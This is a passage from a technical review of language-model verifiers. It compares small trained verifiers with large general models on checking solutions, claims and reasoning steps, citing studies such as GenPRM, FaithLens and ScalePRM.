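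To measure how useful a verifier is, Lu and colleagues imagine drawing answers from a solver until the verifier accepts one. Their "verifier gain" is the improvement this brings. If s is the share of the solver's answers that are right, f the verifier's false-alarm rate and m its miss rate, then

gain = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m] − s

A verifier's gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's own accuracy. In an invented example, the solver is right 60% of the time. A small verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, while a large one accepts 50% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. The large verifier is slightly more accurate (78.8% against 78.0%), but its gain is smaller (14.6 points against 17.1).

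In the real results, larger verifiers were consistently more accurate and raised fewer false alarms. The miss rate was erratic and often rose with size, for instance when the larger DeepSeek models judged answers from other DeepSeek models. Better solvers also tended to miss more errors in their own answers and those of closely related models, and slightly fewer in answers from other families.

Similarity between the solver and the verifier seems to be the reason. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into numerical representations and compared the solver's with the verifier's. The more similar they were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. This fits the self-correction experiments, where models failed to notice mistakes they would have made themselves. Replacing a small verifier with a larger one from the solver's family may therefore help little, and a model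 of the same size from another family could work better.

### The effect of the problem and the solver

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the verifier's ability from two properties of the material it judges. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, both to solve problems and to check the solutions. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average failure rate across all 15 models. The verifiers judged eight attempts per solver and problem, half of them correct where possible.

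Verifiers rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. Case studies suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct answer because their own is wrong.

The solver's strength mainly affected how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the stronger solver's errors were not simply on harder questions. In the examples they examined, weak solvers contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A verifier that mostly checks for contradictions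 would miss the strong solvers' mistakes.

The verifier's own problem-solving ability helped overall, but the benefit depended on difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly rose at all.
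- On easy problems it rose steadily at first, and then small differences among the strongest models came with large differences in checking.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for other models' answers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest for weak and medium solvers on problems of medium difficulty, and it shrank for strong solvers and for very hard or very easy problems. On reasoning in ordinary language, Qwen2.5-7B caught more of Qwen2.5-72B's errors than GPT-4o did, although both caught fewer than half. They conclude that in these cases "the bottleneck is not model capacity" but the way current verifiers look for errors.

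That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The same 15 models set the difficulty scale and acted as verifiers, so most of the verifiers could not reliably solve the hard problems. A model that can solve those problems might still do better, even though these verifiers had similar scores. GPT-4o is also an old model, and OpenAI has not published its size. The evidence better supports the finding that the source of the errors can matter more than the size of the verifier. Changing only the solver changed one verifier's miss rate by 51 points.

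Both studies count a solution as correct if it reaches the right final answer, even through an invalid step, so neither measures how often verifiers miss such logical errors.

### One dataset, three sizes, several ways of training

The verifiers discussed so far in this section are general-purpose models used without further training. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same 50,000 examples. Each example is a programming problem with two to five solutions attempted by one model, exactly one of which passes every test. The verifier has to pick that solution without running the code. The other solutions contain errors the model made naturally.

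In the full training recipe, the verifier writes up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before its verdict and learns "on-policy", meaning from verdicts it produces itself during training. One variant keeps the long reasoning but learns from a fixed set of verdicts collected in advance. Another learns on-policy but writes only short reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices over four test sets, where random guessing would score 32%.

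| Training | 1.5 billion | 14 billion | Points added by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, fixed verdicts | 21.1 | 73.9 | 53 |
| Long reasoning, on-policy | 44.4 | 80.5 | 36 |
| Short reasoning, on-policy | 35.4 | 54.3 | 19 |

Learning on-policy added 23 points to the small verifier and 7 to the large one. Long reasoning helped the large verifier more, adding 26 points to its score and 9 to the small one's. As defined in the earlier worked comparison, the interaction with model size is about −17 points for on-policy learning and about +17 for long reasoning.

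Because of these opposite signs, the question of whether data or size matters more has no single answer. Someone who varied only the source of the verdicts would conclude that good training can partly replace size, while someone who varied only the length of the reasoning would conclude that good training helps only if the model is large enough. Going from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters added 19, 36 or 53 points, depending on how the verifiers were trained. Any claim about whether data or size matters more therefore has to be specific about the kind of training and the sizes compared.

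Some of these gaps have mundane causes. The small verifier trained on fixed verdicts gave a readable answer only 43% of the time, and every unreadable answer counted as wrong. Its readable answers were right about half the time, which is no worse than the full recipe, though it may have answered mainly the easier cases. Much of the 23-point gap may therefore come from failing to finish an answer rather than from misjudging code. The short-reasoning verifiers also started from a different backbone. But with the backbone held fixed, raising the limit on reasoning during training from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens still helped the large verifier more, adding 18 points compared with 7 for the small one.

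The pattern also depended on the test set. In the hardest set, every wrong program passed at least 70% of its tests and so differed only slightly from a correct one. On this set, the 14-billion-parameter verifier scored 67.6% with fixed verdicts and 66.8% on-policy, so on-policy training no longer helped. The larger model still did better than the small verifier, which scored 40.7% with the full recipe.

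Stronger solvers were less of a problem here than in Zhou and colleagues' study. The large verifier's score fell only from 88.0% to 83.7% when the programs came from larger models than those that wrote its training programs. Choosing among several programs may be easier than judging one alone, because the differences between them indicate where errors might be.

The experiment varied how verifiers learn to judge errors but used the same kind of flawed programs for all of them. It therefore can't show whether injected or adversarial errors would help small verifiers more than large ones. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

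### The 2021 result

An early experiment with trained verifiers appears to show clearly that verification can matter more than model size. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters on GSM8K. In the baseline, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions writes one answer. In the verifier method, a generator writes many solutions, a verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The verifier's training labels recorded only whether a solution reached the right result.

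With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter system with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI said the improvement was roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size, a figure separate from the 30-fold compute estimate for CriticGPT. The result depended on the amount of data. With too few problems, the verifiers seemed to memorise the final answers instead of learning anything useful about mathematics. Larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to beat the baseline, which suggests size could make up for some missing data.

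However, the headline comparison changes both the method and the model size, because the small system could choose among many attempts while the large model had only one. The result shows that sampling and checking can help more than using a larger generator, but it doesn't compare a small verifier with a large one.

*TinyGSM* (2023) comes closer, with much smaller models on the same kind of problem. Enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised the share of problems solved by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for enlarging the generator by the same factor. The paper also identifies varied training data as crucial for the verifier.

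### Computation at the time of judging

The amount of computation a verifier uses for each verdict is a third variable, separate from its size and training data. The same model can use more computation by writing out its reasoning, generating several verdicts and taking a vote, or exchanging messages with other models.

Written reasoning helps mainly when the judge has something to work out. In *SLMJury*, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. It lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 96.0% to 85.5% on an altered version of GSM8K, where the judge only had to compare numbers. The new errors were concentrated on partly correct solutions with wrong final answers, where the model followed the plausible steps and missed that the numbers didn't match.

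Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all fail on the same items. The best panel of three in *SLMJury* reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, so the top judges evidently shared nearly all their errors. Repeated votes by one model have the same weakness. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that such votes brought modest gains but could not replace any part of the full training recipe. A verifier trained only on correct verdicts did worse with eight votes than the fully trained one with a single vote.

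Debate among judges has produced conflicting results. In *SLMJury*, three judges criticised one another's verdicts and then revised them. Every combination of judges did worse than its best member alone. When the judges disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed a correct judge in 35–40% of cases. Bi and colleagues, who withheld the reference answer, found large improvements for Qwen3. The table compares the percentage of wrong answers that a single judge and a debating group caught.

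| Judge | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 12.9 | 23.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B in debate | 53.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 34.4 | 36.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-14B in debate | 59.1 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Best single large judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 57.0 | 82.5 | 79.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy also rose by 19 to 27 points, so it had not simply become stricter. Its poor score as a single judge was clearly below what a model of that size can achieve. Debate may help when judges have an argument to examine and mostly add confusion when they only have to match an answer, which would explain the contrast with *SLMJury*. But debate doesn't reliably help across model families. In number theory, it lowered Gemma 3 12B's catch rate from 57.1% to 41.3% and Phi-4's from 41.3% to 33.3%. Bi and colleagues also didn't let the large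 models debate, so the groups of small models used more computation than the single judge they beat.

Another way to get more out of a fixed model, which takes less compute, is to use its uncertainty about the score. Judges usually report a single score, which often leads to ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Suppose a judge gives a score of 15 a probability of 70% for each of two solutions, and puts the remaining 30% on 17 for one and on 12 for the other. Their most likely scores are tied at 15, but their averages are 15.6 and 14.1.

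They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. A finer scale raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Running sixteen evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Splitting the judgement into three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for each criterion alone. These gains are much smaller than the effect of model size in Bi and colleagues' results.

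Comparisons of small and large verifiers should therefore state how much computation each one used. Running a small model with twelve votes and a debate may cost more than getting one verdict from a large model. If a small verifier is meant to save money, it is fairer to compare the models at equal cost than at an equal number of verdicts.

### Checking a step that the verifier cannot follow

Model size probably limits error detection even with perfect training data. To judge whether a step follows, a verifier has to work out why it does or find a counterexample. If the step uses an idea that a small model can't handle, more examples of errors will not help, and the model can only rely on the style of the writing or on whether the conclusion resembles ones in its training data.

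Zhou and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Bi and colleagues all found that better solvers tend to be better judges, which supports this argument. But solving ability does not depend only on size. Lu and colleagues report that reasoning training raised the average solving accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points without changing their size. There are also exceptions to the link between solving and judging. The two largest Qwen3 models in Bi and colleagues' study were much better judges than their average problem-solving ability would suggest.

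A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares results will often reject right answers if it lacks ability, as Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems. The claim about small verifiers, however, is that they miss errors. Misses depended more on how consistent the wrong solution was than on the verifier's ability, and even a 72-billion-parameter model accepted most of the consistent wrong solutions.

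Some problems break the link because they are much easier to check than to solve. A completed Sudoku is correct if no row, column or box repeats a digit. In 3SAT, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, but checking one only requires reading down the list. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers did well on Sudoku, 3SAT and mathematics relative to how well models solved them. Verifiers added less on questions of fact, where checking requires the same knowledge as answering.

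A small model can still fail to carry out an easy check, even when it has everything it needs to do so. In the self-correction experiments, a small model missed most of its natural Sudoku errors, though catching them also required it to interrupt its own work.

Ordinary arguments fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how much each step leaves out. Almost any model has the knowledge to recognize that a rod which conducts electricity need not be metal. The flawed proof about rectangles in Hard2Verify states its false claim in one line, but refuting it requires inventing an arrangement of rectangles that does not appear in the proof. That is closer to solving a problem than to reading a list of clauses, and a small verifier is more likely to fail at it.

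One response is to have the solver write smaller steps, so that each takes less ability to check. But every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 10% of sound ten-step proofs. If each step is split into ten, it will reject about 63% of these proofs, unless the smaller steps also lower its false-alarm rate per step.

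## Small trained verifiers against large general models

Several teams report that a verifier with a few billion parameters, trained on specially built data, matches or beats a leading commercial model many times larger. Small verifiers should lose such comparisons if size limits what they can follow. However, most of these results come from checking whether a document supports a claim. This takes some inference, because a claim may combine facts from several sentences, but it doesn't require judging whether a step in an argument follows from the steps before it.

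### Checking a claim against a document

An early example is *MiniCheck* (2024), which trained a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model on 35,000 examples. About 21,000 came from the existing Adversarial NLI dataset, and GPT-4 helped make the rest. In one method, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only when combined, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence gave a second document that no longer supported the claim. The same claim therefore appeared with both labels, as in Ivanov and colleagues' clean twins.

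On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of mostly model-written claims that people had checked against documents, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% at less than a four-hundredth of the cost of GPT-4, which scored 75.3%. In the same paper, MiniCheck's base model scored 61.4% when trained on all of Adversarial NLI. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million ordinary inference examples scored 61.0%, so having fourteen times as many parameters did not make up for unsuitable data. Size may still have helped a little, since a model with 355 million parameters scored 72.6% after training on MiniCheck's 35,000 examples.

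Four later projects started from larger backbones:

- Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, used Qwen3-4B. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote 86,000 web documents in varied styles and wrote one claim for each. Half the claims were supported, and the others contradicted the document or added something to it. Qwen3-32B and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B then judged every claim, and the verifier learned to prefer the larger model's answers.
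- Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, used Llama 3.1 8B and public data, including MiniCheck's kind of example. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, wrote the reasoning and an explanation for each verdict. After filtering these, the team used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and helpful explanations.
- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, trained Qwen3-4B to find, explain and correct hallucinations. Qwen3-32B wrote answers based on Wikipedia and inserted errors into some of them, including broken steps in chains of reasoning.
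- Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Osiris*, used Qwen2.5-7B and about 40,000 examples built from questions that take two to four steps to answer. GPT-4o wrote the false answers. In one, it replaced the San Francisco Symphony with the Berlin Philharmonic, which the source text also mentioned.

The table compares each verifier with its own backbone and with larger models. The HalluGuard scores are balanced accuracies and the others are F1 scores, all in per cent.

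| Verifier | Test | Untrained backbone | Trained verifier | Larger or commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard (4 billion) | LLM-AggreFact | 73.8 | 75.7 | GPT-4o 75.9, Qwen3-32B 77.6 |
| FaithLens (8 billion) | Cleaned LLM-AggreFact and HoVer | 56.3 | 86.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think 84.4, GPT-5.2 86.1 |
| Diagnosis model (4 billion) | HaluBench and SummEval | 76.7 | 79.7 | GPT-4.1 75.4, Qwen3-32B 81.7, o4-mini 82.6 |
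| Osiris (7 billion) | RAGTruth | 50.1 | 52.7 | GPT-4o 54.8 |

FaithLens was the only small verifier to beat every large model it was compared with, and it led GPT-5.2 by 0.3 points, or roughly four verdicts on a test of about 1,200 examples. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the twelve datasets. The two tied at 82.9% on HoVer, whose claims draw on up to four Wikipedia articles and so require the most reasoning. However, judging 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

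Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) report 77.1% for the published version of HalluGuard, somewhat better than the first version. This is above GPT-4o but still slightly below the earlier figure for Qwen3-32B.

Osiris caught 93.8% of the flawed answers in RAGTruth, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o, but its precision was lower, at 36.6% against 44.6%. For every 100 flawed answers in the test, Osiris wrongly flagged about 162 sound ones, and GPT-4o about 88. A reviewer who wants to miss as few flawed answers as possible may accept the extra false alarms, but the higher recall doesn't show that Osiris is better at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

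### What the backbone could already do

A new small verifier and an older large model differ in backbone as well as in error data. HalluGuard's backbone, Qwen3-4B, scored 73.8% without special training, close to the 74.4% of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about a hundred times larger. Something in how Qwen3-4B was built and prompted had made up for the difference in size before it was trained on flawed claims.

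The training itself added 1.9 points to HalluGuard's average score, and nearly all of this came from two of the eleven datasets. The model gained 11.2 points on claims from Wikipedia and 8.8 on sentences from AI search engines, but an average of only 0.1 on the other nine datasets. On one of those nine, where the verifier checks sentences from models' reasoning against a source, its score fell slightly, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

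Much of the small models' performance depends on writing out their reasoning before they judge. HalluGuard's score fell to 67.6% when Bergeron and colleagues turned reasoning off. Reasoning mattered even more for the diagnosis model. It raised the untrained backbone's score from 64.9% to 76.7%, already above that of GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. Training on constructed errors added another 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the trained model scored 70.1%, about 5 points below GPT-4.1. So the small model's advantage over GPT-4.1 comes more from reasoning before it judges than from the new training data.

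The diagnosis model also had the training data closest to logical errors, with 59% of its examples coming from logic and mathematics tasks. Yet its largest gains were on HaluEval (8.8 points) and RAGTruth (7.2). Its score rose by 1.6 points on one of the two datasets that Liu and colleagues single out as depending on calculation and reasoning, and fell by 1.8 on the other. Either the broken steps taught the model little about reasoning, or these datasets don't contain the kind of error it learned to find.

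FaithLens gives the best evidence that training mattered, because Si and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. Training on all 52,000 original examples with verdicts alone gave a score of 79.1%. The full method, with explanations, filtering and reinforcement learning, scored 86.4% using 28,600 examples. Without the filters it scored 81.2%, so filtering added about 5 points, one of the larger effects of data quality at a fixed model size in these studies.

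*FactCG* (2025) had used the same data to train a classifier with 435 million parameters, which scored 78.2% on the cleaned test. Llama 3.1 8B, about eighteen times as large, scored only 0.9 points more when trained on the same verdicts. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate size, but it suggests that extra parameters help little when the training consists only of "supported" and "unsupported". Most of the larger model's advantage came from learning to write explanations, which a plain classifier cannot do.

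Si and colleagues repeated their method on Qwen2.5 backbones:

| Backbone | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 73.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.1 | not tested |

Here training added 10 to 11 points, while more than doubling the model's size added at most 1.5. The untrained scores did not improve with size. For checking claims against documents, good data can therefore matter much more than size once a model has about 3 billion parameters. Below that, size may matter more. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on Osiris's data reached an F1 of 50.0%, close to the 7-billion model's 52.7%, but a 1.5-billion model reached only 22.2%. Some of that gap may be because the smaller models often failed to produce output in the required format.

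### Whether the large model had a fair chance

Most of these comparisons are between a small verifier trained for the task and a large model that is only prompted. They fairly represent the choice facing a developer who can't train the large model, but they are weak evidence about the effect of model size because the models also differ in training.

The prompt can also lower a large model's score. The FaithLens paper reports a gain of 30 points over the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, which it scored at 56.3%. Seo and colleagues had scored the same model at 67.2% on their own version of the cleaned test. They scored o1 at 85.4%, against 76.8% in the FaithLens paper. With worked examples, o1 reached 88.7% in their study, higher than any score in the FaithLens comparison. The specialised 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored about the same in both studies (81.2% and 80.7%). The cause of the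 gaps is unclear, because the two studies did not use exactly the same datasets and the FaithLens paper took some baseline scores directly from Seo and colleagues' paper. But a harder test should have lowered MiniCheck's score too. The general models may have lost points through the prompt, the averaging or the handling of their output, and the benefit of FaithLens's training is probably smaller than 30 points.

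The choice of general model affects the comparison as much as the prompt does. On FaithLens's test, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 80.7%, ahead of GPT-4o at 76.1% but behind the later GPT-5.2 at 86.1%. HalluGuard and Osiris both use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as their main commercial baseline. The newest general model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so they don't show how small verifiers compare with the current frontier. The nearest recent figure comes from the study of decision models, in which gpt-6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7% on RAGTruth. HalluGuard scored 84.0% on its RAGTruth test, but that test consists of single claims, only 8% of them flawed, so the two scores don't show which verifier is better.

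A small verifier can also score higher on a test that resembles its training data. The diagnosis model gained most on HaluEval, where a model wrote the false answers on request, much as Qwen3-32B had done for the training data. Answer length also predicts many of HaluEval's labels. Lynx, a detector that helped check the diagnosis model's training labels, came from the team that assembled the HaluBench test. The gain on HaluEval is weaker evidence than an equal gain on natural errors would be, though none of this proves that the model used a shortcut.

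### Checking the steps of a solution

For reasoning, the best-known result of this kind comes from GenPRM, a process reward model that writes out an analysis of each step and runs code to check it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of the model on the same 23,000 examples and tested them on ProcessBench.

The solutions came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the errors were natural. To label the steps, Zhao and colleagues had another 7-billion-parameter model continue each solution many times from before and after each step. They divided the success rate after the step by the rate before it and called the step correct if the result was at least 0.8. If 60% of continuations from before a step succeeded and 30% of those from after it did, the ratio would be 0.5 and the step would count as wrong. The older method would have accepted the step because some continuations still succeeded. Like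 the check in SPC's self-play, this ratio measures whether a step helps to reach the answer, not whether it follows from the earlier steps.

QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, then wrote the analysis and code for every step. The team discarded any solution where QwQ's verdicts did not match the labels, which removed about half the data.

The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench. The last column shows the result of combining eight judgements by the same verifier.

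| Verifier | One judgement | Eight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5 billion | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 73.5 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 78.3 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | not given |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | not given |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the 1.5-billion-parameter GenPRM beats GPT-4o and that the 7-billion-parameter version beats a 72-billion-parameter verifier. However, the small models win only when each makes eight judgements, and they lose when each makes one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-4o also comes entirely from harder problems. On school exercises it scored 51.3%, compared with GPT-4o's 79.2%.

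Whether small verifiers beat large general models on this test also depends on which general model they are compared with. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024, score 26 points apart. A paper that listed only GPT-4o would show small verifiers outperforming a commercial model, but o1-mini beat every verifier in the table, including the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM with eight judgements.

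All three GenPRM models learned from the same examples, so their scores also show the effect of size. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the score for a single judgement by 17.9 points, while going from 7 to 32 billion raised it by only 2.4. Document checking shows a similar pattern, with size mattering much less after a large initial gain. o1-mini scores 87.9% on the same test, so the small gain above 7 billion parameters doesn't mean that the verifiers had reached the test's limit. The data may have been the limit instead, because a 32-billion-parameter model may have little to gain from learning from the analyses of another model its size.

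Zhao and colleagues tested two parts of their data separately, using the 7-billion-parameter model. Replacing the older step labels with their own raised the score from 73.2% to 75.2%. A version trained on the same examples without written analysis or code scored only 60.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to reason about each step, which also required more computation per verdict. Zhao and colleagues attribute GenPRM's advantage over earlier verifiers mainly to its better detection of wrong steps.

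Differences in backbone complicate the comparison with those earlier verifiers. GenPRM started from models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while many of the earlier verifiers started from ordinary mathematical models. One experiment removes this difference by comparing GenPRM with its own backbone, before GenPRM's training, as critics of other models' solutions. After three rounds of revision, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose by 1.5 points with the 7-billion-parameter backbone and by 5.8 points with GenPRM. GenPRM's training clearly helped, though this test measures the usefulness of the criticism more than the miss rate.

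Later work has also found gains from better step labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores each step by how far it moves a model towards the right answer. The average on ProcessBench was 34.6% with these labels, up from 27.7% with labels based on repeated continuations. Most of the increase was on school exercises, and both scores are far below GenPRM's.

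### When a large model writes the examples

Large models helped make the training data for almost all of these verifiers. For HalluGuard, a 70-billion-parameter model generated the claims, a 32-billion one generated the reasoning, and a 123-billion one helped filter the results. The objection is that these verifiers still depend on model size through their data. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that labels from stronger models result in "merely distilling the capabilities of stronger LLMs". On this view, a small verifier that does well after such training shows that it can imitate a large model, which was still needed to produce the data.

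The claim concerns the size of the verifier that people use, not the size of the model that made its training examples. If a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to find an error from a larger model's examples, its capacity was not what had held it back. In that sense, distillation is evidence for the claim. The reliance on a larger model for examples is a stronger objection to the idea that clever data construction can replace large models altogether.

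The teachers' scores suggest how far a small verifier can get by imitating a larger model. HalluGuard and the diagnosis model both scored about 2 points below Qwen3-32B, which had written the reasoning or the errors in their training data. FaithLens scored 2 points above its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. A student can outscore its teacher if its labels come from another source, and FaithLens's labels came from existing datasets. But DeepSeek influenced the choice of examples as well as their wording, because Si and colleagues kept an example only if DeepSeek's verdict agreed with the label. This filter removed 14,258 of the 35,554 examples (40%), and without it the score was 2.9 points lower.

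FaithLens also did well without DeepSeek's text. When Si and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning alone, it scored 83.4%, 3 points below the full version. In this stage the model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward for correct verdicts, while an untrained copy of its backbone judged its explanations. A stronger model was still involved, however, because GPT-4o had helped to build the examples used at this stage.

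A cleaner test needs data that no stronger model has written, labelled or filtered. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this for mathematics. Its verifier starts from Qwen2.5-14B, and the same model writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A labelling model then checks each solution sixteen times without being given the correct answers, and the majority vote on each step becomes its label. The team ran this once with Qwen3-32B as the labelling model and once with Qwen2.5-14B itself. *ScalePRM* reports the results as F1 scores on ProcessBench.

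| Labelling model | One check per solution | Vote of sixteen checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9 | 67.5 |

Trained on labels from a model of its own size, the verifier reached 65.1%, above GPT-4o (61.9%) and the untrained 72-billion-parameter model of the same family (61.2%). Using the larger and newer labelling model added 2.1 to 2.4 points and voting added 3.3 to 3.6, so repeated checks by a small model helped slightly more than a single check by a model over twice its size. In a sample of 788 steps, votes by the larger labelling model matched the researchers' own labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for its single checks.

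This result is the strongest evidence here against the distillation objection, and it concerns reasoning steps rather than documents. However, the two large models that the verifier beat had no training for the task, and o1-mini scored almost 23 points higher than the verifier on the same test. Qwen2.5-14B may also have learned from larger models' output during its original training, and no later choice of data can undo that.

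Rahman and colleagues also found that training on written analyses gave a lower score than training on the verdicts alone (65.7% against 67.5%, with the larger labelling model). In GenPRM, written analyses added 15 points. GenPRM's backbones had already learned to reason at length, which may be why they could make better use of the analyses.

Kamoi and colleagues also avoid using a stronger model, by having two programs, the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle, check every step. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the solutions to formal logic problems, and Qwen also wrote formal proofs about school mathematics. Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and A. A model might derive B correctly, then claim that C follows from B and "if A then B". Z3 rejects the second step because both of the cited statements can be true while C is false. C does follow from the full set of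 premises, so this is a logical error in the strict sense, and the model made it without being told to make one.

After training on 40,000 such steps, the Qwen verifier's AUC for telling right from wrong steps in ProcessBench rose from 75.9% to 85.8%, and the Llama verifier's from 67.4% to 77.3%. A small model can therefore get considerably better at checking ordinary mathematics without learning from a larger one. These figures don't show whether the small verifiers would beat a large model, because AUC can't be compared with the F1 scores above. Training helped much less when the verifiers had to choose the best of seven solutions, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points on mathematics and logic.

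Building training data without a stronger model does not guarantee good data. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step scores from final results alone. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, two 7-billion-parameter verifiers from the same line of work scored about 31% on ProcessBench, less than half of GenPRM's score. The successful methods all use a more accurate source of labels, whether a program, a vote or a larger model.

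Unlike labels from a program, labels from a majority vote are reliable only for errors that the model usually catches. If a model catches a certain kind of error in 70% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least nine of sixteen checks will catch it 93% of the time. If it catches the error in only 30% of attempts, a majority will catch it about 3% of the time. Training on the votes would then teach the verifier to accept that error more consistently. Self-labelling can remove a small model's occasional lapses, but for errors it usually misses, the correct label has to come from a formal check, a person or a more capable model.
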